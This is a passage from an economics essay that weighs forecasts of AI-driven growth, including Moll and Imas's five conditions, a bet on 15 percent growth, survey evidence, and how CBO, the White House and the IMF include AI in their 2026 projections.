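|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | 18% | Condition | 12 times as large |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | 30% or more | Possibility | 51 times or more |
| Clark, 2025 | 3–5% | Forecast | 1.6–2.1 times |
| Sevilla and Edelman, 2025 | 10%, by 2035 | Forecast | 4.2 times |
| Amodei, 2026 | 10–15% | Possibility | 4.2–8.1 times |

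The last column follows a suggestion by Moll and Imas that people first decide how much richer they expect to be in 15 years, and only then work out the growth rate. Doubling in 15 years takes growth of only 4.7 percent a year. If growth stays at 2 percent for the first five years, it has to average 6.1 percent over the remaining ten. A tenfold rise takes 16.6 percent a year, and another 15 years at that rate would make the economy 100 times its present size. The exercise is a good check on careless forecasts, but it won't persuade someone who has a specific reason to expect a tenfold rise.

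### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI and think an explosion in its capabilities is already under way. They accept that in theory growth can explode once capital replaces labor, but they dispute the timing. For the next 10 to 15 years, they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely and 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline. They say they are not making a forecast, so the baseline is better read as a rough judgment. It is close to the top of the range that Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, gave a year earlier.

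In their view, double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold at the same time.

Physical work is the obvious obstacle to fast automation across the whole economy. According to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), robots can do three quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, mostly in limited settings, but they can compete with workers on cost for only 0.3 percent of all job tasks. If robot prices keep falling as they have, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent.

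The best answer is that double-digit growth doesn't require robots everywhere. Under the growth theorists' bottleneck formula, making half of all tasks free within ten years could produce growth of about 15 percent a year, even if tasks are poor substitutes for one another. AI might also help engineers lower the price of robots faster than before. But that pace of automation would be hard to reach, and treating the tasks as free ignores the cost of computing and checking.

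**Continued spending on what AI automates.** Baumol's cost disease could shift spending toward what machines can't supply. Moll and Imas give the examples of messy jobs, goods whose value lies in a human relationship, and scarce physical inputs. *Messy Jobs* is also the title of a book by Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu. *Government is a messy job* (Monge, 2026) applies the book to civil servants, who have to process information, settle conflicts between interests and answer for their decisions.

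If people spend half their money on goods whose output AI raises by 30 percent a year and half on goods whose output grows 2 percent, total growth starts at 16 percent. Later growth depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of goods.

| Year | Share spent on automated goods, elasticity 0.5 | Growth | Share spent on automated goods, elasticity 2 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
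| 0 | 50% | 16% | 50% | 16% |
| 5 | 23% | 8.4% | 65% | 20% |
| 10 | 8% | 4.3% | 77% | 24% |

People who expect fast growth can reply that AI will create new products that people want more of, which would push the economy toward the right-hand columns. They can also point out that even with an elasticity of 0.5, output more than doubles in ten years. In that case, though, double-digit growth ends within five years.

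Double-digit growth would require buyers for the output and firms willing to invest. If AI replaces many workers, households may cut their spending, and firms that expect weak sales won't build the capacity to use AI. So far AI has mainly added to demand. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that data center construction has raised American GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because firms import most of the equipment. The accompanying rise in share prices brings the total to about 0.6 percent, and a fall in the stock market could undo much of that gain.

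The counterargument is that all output is income for somebody. The owners of AI companies can spend that income, invest it in more computing power or pay it in taxes that support displaced workers, and central banks can cut interest rates when demand is weak. Governments know how to deal with this obstacle better than the other four.

**No AI-driven cyberattacks that destroy economic value.** Attacks would have to keep getting worse to hold growth down. If they stopped 5 percent of production every year, growth would fall by about five points in the first year and then recover, because the share lost would stay the same. To keep growth at 10 percent instead of 15, attackers would have to stop roughly another 4 percent of remaining production each year. AI can also help defenders find weaknesses first. A more plausible danger is that a few serious attacks would lead banks, hospitals and power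 companies to keep AI agents out of their systems, which would slow adoption.

**Technological progress could become explosive if AI automates research.** Suppose AI does all AI research, AI that is twice as good does twice as much research, and the first doubling in quality takes 12 months. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the next two take 9 and 6.75 months, and the doubling time approaches zero within four years. If each needs three times as much, the next two take 18 and 27 months, and progress slows. In a 2026 paper, Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Korinek revisited how automated research affects growth. Korinek's scenarios with Jones and others leave out most of this feedback.

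That omission is also the best reply to Moll and Imas. The extreme scenario reaches 15 percent growth without an explosion in research, so the fifth assumption can't be necessary for a short burst of double-digit growth. It matters more for whether such growth lasts.

Requiring all five conditions lowers the chance of fast growth, but by less than multiplying their separate probabilities would imply. If each had a 70 percent chance and they were independent, all five would hold only 17 percent of the time. The combined chance is higher because they are not independent, since AI good enough to automate research would probably also speed up automation elsewhere.

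### The bet on 15 percent

Moll has bet on this view. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $40,000 from Moll and $200,000 from Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if American GDP per person, adjusted for inflation, rises at least 15 percent within a year by the end of 2033.

The rise is measured from the previous peak. If GDP per person fell from 100 to 90 in a recession and then rose to 105 a year later, it would have grown 17 percent from its low but only 5 percent from the peak, so Moll would still win.

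At these odds, the two sides break even if the chance of such growth is 20 percent, and a higher chance favors MacAskill. The stakes don't show how far either side's estimate is from 20 percent, so MacAskill could make the bet even if he thought Moll's side more likely to win.

The threshold also makes the bet a poor test of the milder predictions. Growth could run at 12 percent for several years, well within Amodei's range, and Moll would still win. Even the extreme scenario's 15.4 percent would only be close to the threshold, because population growth lowers the per-person figure to about 15 percent.

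EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) suggests that the wager had grown by November. It reports that Moll has staked $80,000 against $20,000 and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is now on MacAskill's side. Robin Hanson, whose 2001 model showed how machines could bring very fast growth, backs Moll. Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes an older bet between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders, which has a higher growth threshold but allows nine more years. Barnett can win if world output exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30 percent in any year before 2043.

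### Weak links in the historical record

Moll and Imas's second assumption depends on how strongly unautomated tasks hold back the rest. Jones and Tonetti (2026) used American history to study this question in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* In a January draft marked very preliminary, they found that machines' productivity had grown at least 5 percentage points a year faster than workers'. Most of the gain from automating a task therefore comes after machines take it over, because productivity in that task then grows at the machines' faster rate.

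By a rough calculation, if machines take over tasks that account for 10 percent of costs, productivity growth rises by about 0.5 points (0.10 × 5). If machines took over all remaining human work, and labor accounts for 60 percent of costs, it would rise by 3 points, from 2 to about 5 percent. Extra investment, or machines that improve faster than in the past, would raise that figure. Poor substitution between tasks would lower it during the transition.

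Jones and Tonetti also simulated the future, with automation speeding up research as well as production. In one version, AI continues the past pattern of the whole private business sector. In the other, it follows the pattern of the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast. The second version is only a partial break with the past, since people still did the research in the computer industry.

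In a summer 2026 article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Charles Jones concludes that weak links slow AI's effect on growth but don't eliminate it. If AI automates nearly all of these links, growth could eventually exceed 5 percent a year, but the acceleration might take decades. Jones joined Anthropic as a paid employee on June 30, and the company first contacted him about a job after the article had reached the proof stage.

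### Epoch AI's change of view

Epoch AI's researchers have moved in the other direction, though they were already favorable to the idea of fast growth. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and found that none decisively ruled it out. They thought AI that could broadly replace human labor could plausibly make the economy grow ten times as fast. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate published in Asterisk, Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth at 65 percent, while his opponent put them at 10 to 20 percent.

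In June 2025 Potlogea and Ho said they now expected explosive growth in a wider range of circumstances, because it appeared so easily in GATE, Epoch AI's model of investment and automation. In the model, growth could exceed 20 percent a year once AI was able to do 30 percent of tasks, even though tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of about 0.6. They then added three factors that slow growth: AI developers who capture only part of the benefit and so invest less, investors who doubt that full automation is possible, and displaced workers who never move to other tasks. With all three, growth still reached 12 percent when AI could do 40 percent of tasks.

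This is good evidence that bottlenecks alone don't rule out double-digit growth, but much weaker evidence about when such growth might come. The GATE model projected 23 percent growth for 2027, which Potlogea and Ho called extremely unlikely. It also put the optimal level of AI investment in 2025 at $25 trillion, 50 times the announced cost of OpenAI's entire Stargate data center project, and they could not fully explain the gap. The model also leaves out the slow spread of technology through firms, which is central to Moll and Imas's first assumption. Potlogea and Ho recommend moderate confidence. They consider it badly calibrated to put the chance of 30 percent growth this century below 1 percent or above 99 percent.

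### What forecasters disagree about

Cunningham's view that forecasters disagree about AI, not economics, fits his list of published forecasts well, since the low estimates mostly assume AI's capabilities stay fixed and the highest assume AGI. But the list usually gives only one view of AI and one model of the economy for each forecaster. A forecaster who expects little from AI may also think bottlenecks strongly limit growth, and the list doesn't show which belief produced the low forecast.

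A survey can separate disagreement about AI's capabilities from disagreement about economics by asking everyone about the same AI. Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026, and traced the experts' disagreement mostly to economics. Their rapid scenario for 2030 includes AI that performs like a highly competent chief executive and robots that do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. The economists forecast 3.5 percent growth in that scenario, close to the roughly 4 percent that their working paper gives for experts.

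Part of the reason is that economists expected fewer people to work. In the rapid scenario, the share of adults in the labor force falls from 62.6 percent to 55 percent by 2050, which by itself lowers growth by about half a percentage point a year. Output per worker would therefore grow about 4 percent a year. Economists were also unsure about growth in this scenario, but their 80 percent range, from 1 to 7 percent, did not reach double digits.

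The groups gave similar forecasts of AI progress, which Noahpinion's *Roundup #80* described as surprising. Economists gave moderate or rapid progress a 61 percent chance, AI experts 62 percent, the public 59 percent and superforecasters 55 percent. The median growth forecast was 2.5 percent in every group, including employees of AI companies. The double-digit predictions of well-known insiders are therefore not typical even of their own industry, at least among those who answered.

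An example shows why beliefs about the economy mattered more. Suppose a forecaster gives the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance, as the average economist did, and expects growth of 3.5 percent in it and 2.3 percent otherwise:

0.14 × 3.5 + 0.86 × 2.3 = 2.5 percent

Raising the chance of rapid progress to 50 percent lifts the forecast only to 2.9 percent. Keeping the chance at 14 percent but assuming 15 percent growth in that scenario lifts it to 4.1 percent. Someone who thinks very capable AI would barely speed up the economy therefore has little reason to change a growth forecast when AI improves.

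Moll and Imas are another counterexample to Cunningham's diagnosis, since they share the technologists' view of AI's capabilities and still expect 4 to 5 percent. But the survey does not completely settle the matter, because its rapid scenario describes what AI can do without specifying what it costs or how many robots exist. If one economist pictures a few expensive machines and another pictures millions of cheap ones, their different answers would count as a disagreement about economics, although they partly disagree about technology. A more precise question would also fix the price, for instance by asking how fast the economy would grow if any firm could rent, for a dollar an hour, an AI system that did any office job. Even then, a survey could not show whose growth forecast is right.

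## What official projections now include

Government forecasters have to choose a number even though economists disagree widely about AI's effect on growth. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) now assumes that AI adds 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. The IMF changed its forecasts several times in 2026, partly in response to AI spending on chips and data centers, not to higher productivity.

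### Why baselines change slowly

CBO publishes one central projection for the economy, which it places "in the middle of the range of likely outcomes" under current law (CBO 2026). A 5 percent chance of double-digit growth hardly shifts the middle of that range, though it may deserve a long discussion, so CBO can write about AI for years without changing its baseline.

To change the baseline, CBO's economists need a figure for each year. They project long-run growth from the number of potential workers and the output of each, using an estimate of TFP in businesses outside farming (CBO, 2025). They also have to decide how much of AI's effect the existing trend already contains, a problem that PwC's baseline had too. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) cites work by Jones showing that output per person has grown at a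 fairly stable rate for 150 years, despite a series of major technologies. AI might only keep growth on that trend, without raising it.

Even a small error in projected productivity growth, in either direction, has a large effect on projected deficits. Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimates that each 0.1 percentage points of annual labor productivity growth changes federal deficits by about $300 billion over ten years, according to a summary on the Chinese site Huxiu.

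### CBO's first number for AI

CBO published its first report on AI on December 20, 2024. The House Budget Committee (2024), which had commissioned it, called it a "qualitative analysis." CBO (2024) described how AI could affect growth, jobs and the federal budget, but said the direction, size and timing of the budget effects were uncertain.

CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2025) followed in January. Its economic forecast reflected developments up to December 4, more than two weeks before the AI report came out. The think tank Third Way notes that the forecast did not highlight generative AI.

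CBO completed its next full forecast in December 2025 and published it early in 2026. This time it listed the adoption of generative AI among the factors supporting growth. Dynan and colleagues report that CBO expects AI to add 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth in nonfarm businesses over the coming decade. According to Fortune (2026), CBO projects that total economic output in 2036 will be 1 percent higher than it would have been without AI.

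The two figures are consistent. Businesses outside farming produce about 75 percent of GDP, so the direct effect after ten years is:

0.1 × 0.75 × 10 = 0.75 percent

Higher productivity also attracts investment, which can account for the rest. Dynan and colleagues found that a boost five times as large raised GDP by about 5 percent after a decade.

CBO's estimate is close to Acemoglu's. Spread over the whole economy, its TFP boost is about 0.075 points a year, compared with his 0.07. Acemoglu expected AI to make GDP roughly 1 percent higher after ten years. CBO attributed the faster productivity growth to wider use of generative AI. The 0.1-point boost was still in its latest projections when Dynan and colleagues wrote in July 2026. CBO's long-term projections run for 30 years, but it had not published an AI assumption for the later decades.

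### A gain that barely changed projected growth

A reader who looked only at CBO's GDP growth forecasts could have missed the change. The January 2025 figures below come from investingLive's *CBO sees lower GDP in 2025 with higher inflation and unemployment* (2025).

| Year | CBO's forecast in January 2025 | In February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| 2027 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 2028 | 1.8% | 1.8% |

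The increase for 2026 came largely from the 2025 tax and spending law and from the end of a government shutdown. For later years, CBO (2026) describes growth as "generally the same" as it had projected a year earlier, because some changes raised output and others lowered it.

Slower workforce growth was the main offset to AI. Fortune reports that CBO halved its forecast of population growth to 0.3 percent a year, which leaves 2.4 million fewer working-age Americans in 2035. That is about 1 percent of the working-age population. If output falls in proportion, GDP loses about 1 percent, almost exactly what AI adds. GDP then grows as fast as before, but each worker produces more. A forecaster can therefore become more optimistic about AI without raising a growth forecast, and comparing GDP forecasts alone would miss the change.

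Third Way reports that CBO raised its forecast of average annual growth from 1.6 to 1.8 percent and calls faster TFP growth a key part of the increase. This is hard to reconcile with the table. If CBO had already forecast growth of 1.8 percent in each of the first three years, a ten-year average of 1.6 percent would have required growth to fall to about 1.5 percent from 2029 on. CBO would then have had to raise its forecasts for those later years noticeably, and it says it did not.

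The two averages probably cover different periods. CBO's 30-year projections have a lower average growth rate than its ten-year ones because they include later decades in which an aging population holds growth down. Even if the increase were genuine, AI could explain only about half of it, since 1 percent more output after ten years adds about 0.1 percentage points a year to growth. Nominal GDP, which includes price changes, did rise in the new projections, but mostly because CBO expected tariffs to raise inflation.

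### Whether 0.1 points is too much or too little

Luck thinks CBO acted too early. American labor productivity grew 1.3 percent a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown 2.4 percent a year since 2022, but he attributes the pickup to the pandemic. Firms had kept more staff than they needed, and output per hour rose as they worked off the surplus. He cites a San Francisco Fed estimate that TFP, adjusted for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment, rose only 0.07 percent in the year to early 2026, while labor productivity rose 2.5 percent. Across industries, labor hoarding predicted where productivity had picked up, but none of six measures of AI use did.

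This is good evidence that AI did not cause the pickup, but the 0.1 points that CBO credits to AI depend on firms using more AI in the future. Luck estimates that the government would have to borrow up to $2.2 trillion more over ten years if the effect of the staffing adjustment disappeared. At $300 billion for each 0.1 points, that implies a productivity shortfall of about 0.7 points a year, seven times CBO's figure for AI. If CBO has misread the pickup, most of the extra borrowing will result from its assumptions about the rest of the economy.

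Douglas Elmendorf, who led CBO from 2009 to 2015, thinks the number is too low. He told the news service The Center Square that if he were writing a forecast now, he would "put in a bigger boost" from AI, but he didn't give a figure and added that he didn't think anybody could know the right one. (The Center Square describes the 0.1 points as coming on top of the 1.1 percent TFP growth that CBO projects. The 1.1 percent already includes them.)

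Elmendorf, Dynan and Sheiner calculated how larger boosts would affect federal debt, which CBO expects to rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056. An extra 0.5 points of TFP growth a year would leave GDP 16 percent higher after 30 years and lower the debt by 39 percentage points of GDP. But 30 of those 39 points come from government spending growing more slowly than the economy. Social Security payments to people who have already retired, for example, rise with prices rather than wages. If Congress kept spending in line with incomes, as it mostly has for programs other than Social Security and health care, much of the improvement would disappear.

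Dynan and her co-authors present these as scenarios, not forecasts, and assign them no probabilities. The scenarios show why a budget office would be cautious about projecting a larger boost to growth from AI. Lawmakers could treat the lower projected debt as money to spend, and if the growth then failed to arrive, they would already have spent it.

### The White House's 3 percent

In April 2026, the White House's *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* projected real GDP growth of 3.0 percent a year over an 11-year budget period. The think tank AEI points out that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects 1.8 percent, including a boost from AI. After 11 years, the economy would be about 14 percent larger under the White House projection than under CBO's.

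AI explains little of that gap, at least at first. The White House's *Economic Report of the President* (2026) credits the 2025 tax law with 1.1 to 1.2 points of extra growth a year in its first four years, which accounts for nearly all of the difference between its forecast and CBO's. CBO also includes the law but estimates a much smaller effect. The difference is political, since the administration is forecasting the success of its own policy.

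The tax law's boost covers only four of the 11 years, so something else would have to sustain 3 percent growth after that. AI would have to add about 1.3 percentage points a year to do that alone, which is 13 times CBO's figure and close to the high forecasts of 2023.

The administration has also used AI to argue for lower interest rates. Kitco's *US budget deficit to grow to $1.853 trillion in FY2026, CBO says* (2026) describes the expected productivity boost as central to that argument, which Kevin Warsh had adopted as the nominee to lead the Federal Reserve. The usual reasoning is that higher productivity holds down inflation by lowering firms' costs. But it also makes investment more profitable, so firms want to borrow more, which pushes interest rates up. CBO gives more weight to this second effect. Its *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) lists faster productivity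 growth as one reason interest rates stay above their average of the past decade. Mihov, the INSEAD economist, told Feng that cutting rates in the hope of an AI miracle was too optimistic because the miracle had not happened.

### The IMF in 2026

The IMF updates its *World Economic Outlook* four times a year, and its main forecasts cover only the current year and the next. A productivity gain as small as CBO's would add about 0.2 percent to output in that time. Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports that the IMF's economists estimated a larger effect, a net loss of about 0.3 points of world growth in one year, from closing the Strait of Hormuz, an oil shipping route.

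| Edition | World growth in 2026 | World growth in 2027 | Treatment of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 3.3% | 3.2% | Investment supports growth, and productivity could add more |
| April | 3.1% | 3.2% | Productivity could be better or worse than expected |
| July | 3.0% | 3.4% | Investment boom moderates, with no added productivity |
| October | 3.1% | 3.4% | Boom in AI demand moderates |

In January 2026, the IMF raised its growth forecast for the year by 0.2 points, partly because of stronger investment in technology, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk*. The baseline forecast did not include a possible productivity gain from AI of 0.1 to 0.8 points a year in the medium term, which would raise world output by 0.5 to 4 percent over five years. IMF economists had already estimated in 2024 that the gain could be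 as high as 0.8 points.

By April 2026, war in the Middle East had lowered the growth forecast. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook, April 2026* (2026) listed a reassessment of expectations about AI and productivity among the main risks to growth. It also listed faster productivity gains as a possible source of higher growth.

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update* (July 2026) gives the clearest account of what its baseline includes. IMF economists assumed that the AI investment boom would moderate and that there would be "no exogenous boost to productivity growth," meaning that they did not add an AI gain to what their forecasts already implied. But they also expected continued "productivity strength" to support American growth, so the forecast still includes any part of that strength that comes from AI.

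Growth figures for early 2026 show that exports of AI hardware were driving the revisions. The four largest net exporters of that hardware, Taiwan, South Korea, Thailand and Malaysia, grew on average 4.4 points faster in the first quarter, at an annual rate, than the IMF had expected. The rest of the world grew 0.3 points slower than expected. South Korea grew at a 7.5 percent rate, compared with the IMF's forecast of 1.8, even though it imports much of its energy from the Middle East. The IMF then raised its 2026 forecast for South Korea by 0.7 points, to 2.6 percent, because other countries were buying its chips. Those exports are weak evidence of how much the buyers will gain from using the chips.

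In October, the IMF raised its forecast for world growth in 2026 by 0.1 percentage points. *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026) reports that strong AI investment was offsetting the effects of the war, even with oil above $100 a barrel. The IMF still assumed that the boom in AI demand would moderate (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). The United States and China accounted for more than three quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment, so the forecast depends on the spending plans of a few companies.

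In June, the World Bank (2026) likewise kept AI's productivity gains out of its central forecast. It presented them in an illustrative scenario that draws on Aghion and Bunel's work, and called AI's effect on productivity "highly uncertain." More capable AI models have so far influenced official forecasts mainly by encouraging business investment and AI adoption. Neither CBO nor the IMF has tied a forecast revision to a measure of what AI can do, such as METR's time horizon.

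### Investment and productivity in current GDP

The boom the IMF describes is still small, at about 0.3 percent of American GDP by Furman's November 2026 estimate. At CBO's rate of about 0.1 percentage points a year, productivity gains from AI would match that in three years.

Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve saw little effect of AI on national productivity so far, but found a clearer effect on prices. By mid-2026, the surge in data center investment had raised the prices of memory chips and other inputs enough to push up overall inflation. For now, this weakens the argument that AI justifies cutting interest rates, because building AI has increased demand before most of the savings from using it have arrived. Furman told Feng in July that AI was still mainly a source of demand in the American economy, though its effect on what the economy can supply might be growing.

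Official growth forecasts could fall because of AI even as it makes the firms that use it more productive. The IMF's July update describes how this might happen. Investors lower their expectations of AI profits, companies cut spending on data centers, share prices drop, and households that own shares buy less. Countries that export chips would be hurt through trade.
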